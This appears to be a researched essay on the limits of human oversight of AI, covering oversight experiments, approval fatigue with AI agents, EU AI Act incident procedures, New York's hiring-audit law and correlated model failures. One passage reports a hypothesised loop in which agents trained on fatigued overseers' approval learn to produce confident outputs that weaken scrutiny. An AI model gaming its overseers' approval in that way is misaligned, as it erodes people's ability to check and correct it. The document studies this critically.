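### What experiments have found

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. Whether experiments support this warning depends partly on what counts as success. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards, each more demanding than the last: a person can take over when the AI fails, a person can find the AI's errors, or the person and the AI together can perform better than either alone.

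*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how people and AI performed alone and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.23.

The averages combine two opposite results, which match the arithmetic of the thousand scans. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse, by 0.54. Explaining the AI's output or stating its confidence made no significant difference. The results also varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that laboratory tasks may not represent AI in real workplaces. Most of the tasks asked people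 to choose from fixed options, so the pooled figures are weak evidence about oversight of software that writes reports or carries out long tasks.

Overseeing a system is harder when it breaks down gradually. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. They told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. During the study, its advice was right 90 per cent of the time in the first ten trials, then 60 per cent, then 50 per cent, and finally never. Half the participants saw the advice before answering. The other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice, a technique known as *cognitive forcing*.

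In the first ten trials, participants were right 81 per cent of the time. That works out to about 89 errors across all participants, compared with the 48 the AI would have made alone. As the AI got worse, participants did better than it did, but worse than people who had not yet seen its advice. By the last ten trials, all of the AI's advice was wrong and participants' accuracy had fallen to 58 per cent. Since there were only two possible answers, they rejected the bad advice only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

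Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice did not help. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. Their first answers were about as accurate as before, but they were less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. The experiment compressed a breakdown into 40 trials, always in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched sound and image as an extra clue, so it is unclear which change caused the result there, although the clue should have made the failure easier to notice.

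Overseers can also pick up a system's errors and repeat them later. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Volunteers diagnosed an invented disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a picture, helped by an AI that made systematic errors in one direction. After 60 pictures with the AI, they classified 25 more alone, which showed whether they had adopted its bias. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time and others read the equivalent statement that it was right 80 per cent of the time. Those who read about errors followed less of the bad advice and adopted less of the bias. A general warning also reduced bias in a second experiment. This approach has limits, since in a third experiment, with 243 people, participants with AI support still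 made more errors than those who worked without it.

The overseer's own work can affect the system too. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, describes an experiment in which 20 operators used AI-assisted ultrasound to scan the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8 per cent accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2 per cent accurate after. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on who held the probe. Five patients are too few for a general conclusion, but the range shows that a radiologist who receives a finished scan has a different task from someone who also produces the image. The review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes for the worse as well as for the better. Once the hospital knows the true diagnoses, it can calculate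 both of an overseer's rates from those records.

### Where oversight worked

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its error rate can't explain why adding people raised accuracy in one and lowered it in the other. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. On this view, an experienced radiologist can improve on a mediocre tool, while a junior doctor overseeing an excellent one may make its results worse.

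Another approach limits what the overseer has to decide. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose freely. The method focuses the overseer's attention on uncertain cases and prevents some wrongful overrides. But it also reduces the overseer's causal power, because nobody checks the answers the system is confident about, and the overseer cannot pick an answer outside the set even when she knows it is right.

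Sterz and colleagues add that people who have practised on a system's errors can become better at spotting them later. Similarly, the warnings in Vicente and Matute's study led people to follow bad advice less often because they expected some of it to be wrong. In the heart-sound study, by contrast, participants read only that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, and the researchers suspect that this led them to trust it too much. A hospital could tell its staff, at no cost, that the tool gets 4 cases in 100 wrong, though the evidence that such warnings help comes from volunteers and a fictitious disease.

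### Agents that wear down their overseers

An *AI agent* carries out a task in several steps with little human direction, for example by searching files, writing code and sending messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them.

The person who uses an agent is usually also its overseer, so she has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's requests, checking its steps and foreseeing their consequences. Agents produce plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and they repeatedly ask for permission. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

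People overseeing an AI system often rely on shortcuts to judge its work. According to research reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues, chatbot users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the plan is misleading or the tests are incomplete.

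Over months, the overseer may also lose skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less ready when the machines fail. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI, may no longer notice a deliberate omission. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 multicentre observational study of the risk that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI. Such a study can show that performance fell after AI was introduced, but it cannot rule out every other cause.

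Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve confident summaries without reading further, training can reward agents for producing more of them, which makes careful oversight even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop, and they don't report a system in which anyone has observed the whole loop.

The heart-sound experiment shows that people accept bad advice from machines, but permanent damage to judgement is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' accounts of their own experience and on early findings that people who write essays with AI show weaker connectivity between brain regions. Weaker connectivity may only mean that the task was easier, and it doesn't measure whether someone can spot a dangerous command.

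Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action whose later steps the user hasn't seen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that people seldom study them closely and that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session. A third is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that flexible systems will always fail sometimes, and that training systems on the approval of tired overseers is a poor way to align them. The first reply is the most persuasive because it rests on a difference in the task rather than on a forecast, although it doesn't show that people can't learn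 to handle the harder task.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents around the overseer's attention, and want employers to protect the overseer's skills. They group their proposals under six headings. The examples in the table apply these proposals to a programmer who oversees a coding agent.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | She writes down her own solution before she sees the agent's |
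| Decision design | The agent may edit test files freely but needs permission to delete data, and related changes reach her in one batch |
| Behavioural monitoring | Her employer plants known errors in the agent's work and counts how many she catches |
| Trainings and exercises | She regularly writes code without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes enforced breaks and shares long tasks with colleagues |
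| Role design | She does not approve work from which she benefits, and her targets don't reward quick approval |

The heart-sound experiment casts doubt on the first example, since it tested almost exactly that remedy and found no benefit. Writing down one's own answer may still be worthwhile, because Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time. It seems wise for the overseer to adopt the practice without relying on it to catch errors.

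An employer can plant errors in the agent's work to measure directly how many a programmer catches. But a programmer who rejects everything will catch them all, so the employer also needs to know how often she rejects correct work. If she overrides the agent less often over time, she may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use it for other purposes, such as performance reviews, and that people may learn to score better without doing the job better.

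Breaks, rotation and separate roles don't depend on the overseer noticing her own fatigue, but they require more people. Practice without the AI uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. An individual overseer can seldom arrange any of this herself, so her employer has to decide that her attention is worth the expense.

### What a perfect overseer could not decide

If all these remedies worked perfectly, the radiologist would override all 50 wrong outputs and none of the 950 right ones, and every report she signed would be correct.

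She still has no say in whether the hospital should use the tool. The money might have paid for another radiologist, and some patients might object to software that changes their place in the queue. Correct reports don't settle either issue. Similarly, a judge who receives predictions about which defendants will fail to appear in court could correct every mistaken one without deciding whether courts should jail people based on predictions. Gaube and colleagues note that scholars have questioned whether human oversight is ethically defensible at all in some areas, such as lethal autonomous weapons. That question would remain even if the operator never made a mistake.

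The radiologist's corrections also do not help patients whose scans she never reads. If many hospitals use the tool, it may make the same error on the same kind of patient in all of them (a correlated failure), but she would see only the cases she had already corrected.

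## How governance of the wider ecosystem works

The regulator is responsible for finding a mistake that a CT tool makes in many hospitals, and this work also forms a loop. Authorities and companies admit systems to the market, divide up the duties, collect reports, investigate faults, correct or withdraw systems, and eventually revise the rules for later systems. A radiologist can complete her loop in minutes, but the regulatory loop takes at least days or weeks, and years when the remedy is a new law.

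The EU's AI Act covers every step, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Under the Act, the *provider* is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system.

| Step | Who acts | On what information | How long it takes |
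|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | The provider, and for most medical AI an outside assessor | Technical documentation and test results | Before the first sale, and again after a substantial change |
| Allocate duties | Legislators, then companies in their contracts | Who built, branded or changed the system | Before use, though duties can move later |
| Collect reports | Deployers and providers | Performance data, complaints, incidents | Up to 15 days after a serious incident comes to light |
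| Investigate | The provider, then a national authority | Reports, records and the system itself | First measures within 7 days of the report; no fixed limit for the full evaluation |
| Correct or withdraw | The provider, under orders from the authority | The authority's findings | Up to 15 working days, plus months if the provider refuses |
| Revise the rules | Legislators and the Commission | Experience with all the other steps | Months to years |

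### Admission to the market

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements through a *conformity assessment*. Providers of hiring software assess their own products, but a CT tool needs a *notified body*, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most AI-enabled medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software, already need a notified body under the EU's medical device law, which makes them high-risk under the Act as well.

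Article 49 also requires providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to register them in an EU database. The requirement does not cover AI in medical devices because those devices have their own database.

A notified body judges a tool on the evidence available at the time. If the developer later changes the tool substantially, it needs a new assessment. But when a hospital buys a new scanner, only the tool's inputs change, so nobody has to reassess it, even if it immediately starts raising false flags. The provider also chooses and pays the notified body, which gives that body a commercial reason to be lenient, although it could lose its approval for being too lenient.

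Most of these duties have not yet begun. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. A CT tool on sale in July 2028 could therefore remain in hospitals for years under the device law alone. Its developer would have a reason to delay a major improvement, since a significant design change would make the tool subject to the AI Act.

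### Duties along the supply chain

A software firm may build a tool that a scanner manufacturer sells under its own brand and a hospital adjusts to local patients. Article 25 determines which of them has the provider's duties. A company that puts its name on an existing high-risk system becomes the provider, unless a contract allocates the duties differently. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, also becomes the provider. For example, a hospital that uses a general-purpose chatbot to sort emergency patients by urgency becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

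The original provider must then cooperate with the new one and supply the information and technical access it needs. But under Article 25, a company that has clearly ruled out its system being changed into a high-risk one does not have to hand over its documentation. The hospital that ignored the chatbot's terms would then have all the duties of a provider but might lack the information to carry them out. That may be fair to a hospital that knew the terms, but it does not make the emergency patients any safer.

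### Monitoring and incident reports

Once a system is in use, one way authorities get information about it is through the provider's monitoring. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, data on how it interacts with other AI systems. Much of this data has to come from deployers, so a hospital that doesn't record when staff override the system can't report those overrides to the provider. Providers may also not look very hard for faults in their own products.

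The second channel is for serious incidents. The law firm Freshfields lists the four outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident can qualify even if the system caused the outcome only indirectly, for example because a doctor acted on its wrong output.

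According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days from the moment the provider learns of the incident, or in some cases from the moment the deployer does. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident and inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

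For medical devices, providers report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act, and report harm to health under the device law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it can split the reports about a single fault between two systems. If a CT tool misses more bleeds in one ethnic group, the injuries should be reported under the device law and the possible discrimination under the AI Act. An official who reads only one set of reports may not see the connection.

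Unreported near misses are a larger gap. The European Commission (2025) points out in its draft guidance on incident reporting that the Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", and requires reports only of serious ones. If a radiologist overrides a false flag and nobody is harmed, Article 73 does not require anyone to report it. Good human oversight can therefore hide a bad tool from the regulator, much as the factory inspector's extra effort hid the deteriorating machine. The regulator may learn of the fault only when a less careful hospital harms a patient. Monitoring data under Article 72 could fill the gap, but only if hospitals record their overrides and the provider analyses them.

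People also cannot report faults they do not notice, and few participants in the heart-sound experiment remarked that the AI had got worse. The number of unreported AI incidents is hard to estimate because they leave no record. A regulator that receives three reports in a year cannot tell from that number whether the tools are safe or hospitals are not reporting incidents.

### A faulty CT tool in 2029

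Suppose that in 2029 a developer redesigns its CT tool, and the new version misses small bleeds on images from one make of scanner. A hospital in Porto sends a patient home with an undetected bleed, and he returns with lasting damage. A senior radiologist rereads the first scan and suspects the tool is at fault. The hospital has to tell the developer "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

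The developer then reports to the national authority. For AI in regulated products, this is normally the authority that already supervises those products (myctrl.tools, *Article 74.3*), so Portugal's device regulator would handle the case. Under the next paragraph of Article 74, reproduced by activeMind.legal, if the product law's own procedure offers equivalent protection, it replaces the AI Act's withdrawal procedure. The device law's deadlines may differ, so the timetable below uses the AI Act's, which would apply directly to a system such as hiring software. The timetable assumes that everyone takes the full time allowed and that the authority needs 60 days for its evaluation.

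| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital connects the missed bleed with the tool |
| 1 | The hospital tells the developer |
| 15 | The developer reports to the national authority |
| 22 | The authority takes its first measures |
| 75 | The authority completes its evaluation and orders the developer to correct or withdraw the tool |
| 96 | The developer's 15 working days run out, and the authority restricts or bans the tool in its own country and notifies the others |
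| About 187 | Three months have passed without an objection, so the ban counts as justified and other countries must restrict the tool too |
| About 280 | If a country or the Commission has objected, the Commission's six months to decide whether the ban was justified run out |

The quickest route to an EU-wide remedy is an order from a single country. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, a company ordered to correct a system must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. If the developer obeys the Portuguese order, hospitals in Poland and Ireland will also get the corrected version. The slower steps, from day 96 on, matter only if the developer refuses or does too little.

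The delay can still harm patients. Suppose 200 hospitals each process 20 head scans a day with the tool, and the new version misses one more bleed in every 1,000 scans than the old one. That adds four missed bleeds a day, or about 380 by day 96 and 750 by day 187. Radiologists will catch some of them, and the developer or the hospitals can switch off the tool at any time. The authority's first measures could also remove most of the danger by day 22. But the Act sets no deadline for the full evaluation, and an authority with few specialists could easily take longer than 60 days.

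### General-purpose models

Some AI models underlie many products. The same language model might draft radiology reports, answer customers and write code. No single national authority sees all these uses, so the Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising the companies behind such *general-purpose models*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

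The Omnibus also extended the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. As Cuatrecasas explains, the office alone now supervises most systems that a company or corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and fine companies that break the rules. Device authorities still supervise AI in medical devices.

A hospital that uses a CT tool containing a general-purpose model therefore depends on the device authority to oversee the tool and the Commission to oversee the model. If a fault in the model leads to wrong reports, the device authority has to recognise the source and alert the Commission, which may already have heard of similar errors in non-medical products. Providers of the most capable models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the law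 firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance does not address that duty.

### What happened in New York

New York City has had a simpler version of this loop since July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have examined the results. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

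The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects members of different groups. If the tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio, but it does not prohibit them from using a tool with a low one.

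For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. The employers were drawn at random from a list made up mainly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

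According to the study, the 95 per cent of employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets this test. Two companies can buy identical software and have different duties because one gives more weight to its recruiters' opinions. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

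The sample probably represents professional jobs better than shop or warehouse work, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. These limits affect the count but not the main finding, which is that the law's design prevents anyone outside a company from knowing whether the company complies, even with more time and a better sample.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published, only nine were below 0.8. But *Null Compliance* reports that auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues (2024) for *Auditing Work* said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. They also said that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. That may have been good legal advice, because a published low ratio could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case, which could cost the employer more than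 the fine for publishing nothing, at most $547,500 a year. The interviews cannot show how common this is, but the law gives employers a motive to publish only good results.

Independent auditors do not solve this problem by themselves. Local Law 144 binds employers, but they usually lease the tool, and neither they nor their auditors normally have access to the vendor's model and training data. *Null Compliance* also cites research on air pollution that found both regulated firms and third-party auditors had reported false data. The paper found no proof of false figures in New York, but its method could not have detected them.

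The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the city's 311 hotline with complaints of their own so that they could measure how many went missing. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer the complaint was about.

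The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems, some involving the auditor's independence. The department had rarely used the technical help available from another city office. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits, note that the 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had already posted an audit. The review therefore could not have found employers that used a tool without posting an audit.

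The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is a weak defense, because the department had few ways to find any. Limited resources are a more serious concern, since searching for unreported tools takes staff. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The recommendations it declined included researching why so few people complain and creating a process for finding violations without a complaint.

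*Null Compliance* reports that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. If the study is right, the city council would have to change the law before the department could investigate proactively.

The city has a similar problem with its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that the Comptroller has criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson answered that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Agencies may have become more open or may have bought more software, and it is not possible to tell which from the total alone.

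The AI Act may not fail in the same way as New York's Local Law 144, because European authorities can order a provider to withdraw a faulty system, while the New York law does not prohibit biased ones. But European authorities will also depend on companies to report against their own interests, and the New York findings show that an authority may learn little if it waits for those reports.

### Revising the rules

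Changing a rule that doesn't work is usually the slowest step. The Omnibus was fast by the standards of EU law, taking about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to publication in July 2026. It mostly gave companies more time, because the technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies they needed were not ready. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to begin only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will begin then even if the standards are late again.

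Guidance can be late too. The Act required the Commission to publish its guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the draft did not appear until late September. According to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), an Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 requires employers to notify workers when they use AI in employment decisions. In June the state was still working on the rules on what the notice must contain, and it had postponed the public hearing on them.

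American legislators have chosen different alternatives to New York's approach. The same Illinois law prohibits the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect, while New York only requires employers to publish figures. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits. Notices cost less, but a job applicant who reads one still won't know whether the tool is biased.

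New York City has put more money into enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's article for companies that may face the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, describes plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September 2026 the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over alleged violations of the city's delivery worker laws. The settlement requires a monitoring system that lets workers send information about their trips directly to the department. The case did not concern Local Law 144, but this way of gathering evidence addresses that law's main weakness, since the department no longer has to rely on the company alone.

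### While the patient is on the table

Better data could speed up much of this loop. Suppose the 200 hospitals sent the regulator every result from the CT tool immediately and, unrealistically, also knew every true diagnosis the same day. The faulty version of the tool misses two bleeds per 1,000 scans, up from one, which raises the total across all the hospitals from about four a day to about eight.

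The regulator still could not recognise the fault on the first day. The old version would miss between one and eight bleeds on about 96 days out of 100, so eight misses in one day could be chance. After a week, the total would be about 56 instead of 28, which the old version would be very unlikely to produce. The regulator could then order every hospital to switch off the tool that afternoon, but by then the tool would have missed bleeds in about 28 more patients than the old version would have. Only the person reading each scan could have corrected the result in time.

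## Harms that no single overseer can see

Some harms don't appear in any single scan or in the records of any single hospital or employer. They depend on whether many systems make the same mistakes about the same people, or on what many systems do together. More time and better training would not help an overseer find these harms, because the evidence lies outside the system she watches.

### Ten employers

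Suppose ten employers screen applicants with software, and each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the qualified ones. A qualified applicant applies to all ten. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and defer to it, they all make the same decision, and the chance is one in ten. This is an example of *correlated failure*, in which many users of AI make the same error on the same people because they rely on the same model or data.

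In both cases, each employer's overseer sees a tool that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. She could check every rejection in her company and still not know which case she was in. A bias audit like the one New York City requires would also give each employer the same figures in either case. She lacks a list of the people the other employers rejected. Even two employers could learn something by comparing lists. Of 1,000 qualified people who applied to both, both would have wrongly rejected about 10 if their errors were independent, and 100 if they used the same model.

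Now suppose the ten employers share a model, but each has an overseer who corrects half of the wrong rejections. The model wrongly rejects 10,000 of every 100,000 qualified applicants. If the overseers judge independently, the chance that all ten miss the same applicant is one in 1,024. Their separate judgments restore the diversity that the shared model removed, so only about 10 people in 100,000 are rejected by every employer.

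The result depends heavily on how independent the overseers are. In the last three rows of the table, the overseers are equally good, since each corrects half of the wrong rejections at her own company.

| What the overseers do | Qualified applicants rejected everywhere, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| They always accept the model's decision | 10,000 |
| Each corrects half of the wrong rejections, independently of the others | about 10 |
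| Each corrects 90 per cent of the obvious half and 10 per cent of the rest | about 1,700 |
| All correct the same half | 5,000 |

Overseers can come to share a bias by having the same training or reading the same explanation from the same model. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people also adopted an AI's systematic errors and repeated them when they worked without its help.

### Reading along the rows

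Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) developed a theory of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers in a market rely on the same algorithm, much as a region might grow a single crop. The paper showed mathematically that each employer can be right to adopt a shared algorithm because it is more accurate than the employer's own recruiters, yet employers as a group can end up with worse hires than if they had all relied on their own independent recruiters.

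In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed a way to measure *outcome homogenisation*, the extent to which the same people get bad results from every system. They suspected that shared components were a cause. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data did fail the same people more often, but the results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed.

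*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to commercial products. The method can be pictured as a spreadsheet in which each row is a person or a test case, each column is a system, and a cell contains a 1 if that system got that case wrong. An ordinary evaluation averages a column to get one system's error rate, but Toups and colleagues looked across the rows and called a row of all 1s a *systemic failure*.

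Researchers examined records of how products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies performed on eleven datasets of text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022, with three competing products for each task. In one test of recognising spoken digits, the products' error rates were 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. If the errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9 per cent. In all eleven datasets, the three products failed together and succeeded together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

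Improving a single product did little for the people whom every product failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative became more accurate on one dataset. It corrected 78 texts that both rivals had also got wrong, but it made new errors on 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number of texts that all three products got wrong did not fall. Across all the improvements studied, cases that the other two products got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors a product could have fixed, but only 10 per cent of those it did fix. Amazon's engineers could see that their own tool had improved, but they would have needed their rivals' results to see that these shared failures had not declined.

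The same paper suggests that overseers may not restore diversity. Two models and two board-certified dermatologists classified 656 images of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Both pairs failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. The models' errors looked independent on images that both dermatologists got right, but the models tended to fail together on images that both dermatologists got wrong. Doctors like these would therefore have helped least as overseers when the models shared an error. However, two dermatologists are a very small sample, and they were not overseeing the models.

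Compared with what independent errors would produce, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often for patients with the darkest skin and slightly less often for those with the lightest. The dermatologists' joint errors did not differ significantly by skin tone.

### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers that buy large language models from different suppliers may get less diverse decisions than the number of suppliers suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If every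 employer buys the best model it can find, their errors may therefore become more alike.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs and simulated a market of 20 firms, each interviewing its top-rated quarter of applicants. If the firms picked at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. The figure was 75 per cent when all the firms used the same model for the same job description, and about 20 per cent when each firm used a randomly chosen model. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm were presumably poor candidates, so these figures don't measure how many were wrongly excluded.

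Part of the similarity may come from *post-training*, the stage in which developers take a *base model*, trained to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared base and post-trained versions of ten open models from ten companies. Each model chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The base models systemically excluded 5.6 per cent of applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3 per cent.

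Most of the increase has a harmless explanation. The post-trained models relied more on skills, degrees and experience, so they agreed more about who was better qualified. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. The exclusion rate was 20.1 per cent for older applicants and 14.5 per cent for younger ones.

An employer that audits its own model might find an age gap in its callbacks, but it could not find out whether the older applicants it turned away did any better elsewhere. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standard audits that measure how closely different firms' biases match. The experiment used fairly small models and short profiles, with no recruiter involved, so its percentages are not estimates for real job markets.

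*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three companies' models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. This is only weak evidence that the models produce their forecasts in similar ways, because each error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters working independently would have identical errors if both answered "50 per cent" every time.

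### Hard questions and fixed vacancies

The choice of baseline affects the other studies too. Two students can both fail the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two sets of exam questions that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

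That could mean the models are more independent than earlier studies suggested. But the researchers had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. Jo and colleagues found hardly any excess agreement when they analysed only OpenAI's models. It appeared only when they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it exists, and that for one of the two datasets they cannot tell which explanation is right. So a regulator that collected data only from users of similar models might miss a correlated failure even with perfect records.

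Toups and colleagues had left difficulty out of their baseline because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, or for a person. They found that all three products failed on some photographs of faces that human annotators had little trouble with. They also point out that the consequences for the person are the same whatever the cause, so someone whose voice no product can recognise is locked out even if her voice isn't "hard".

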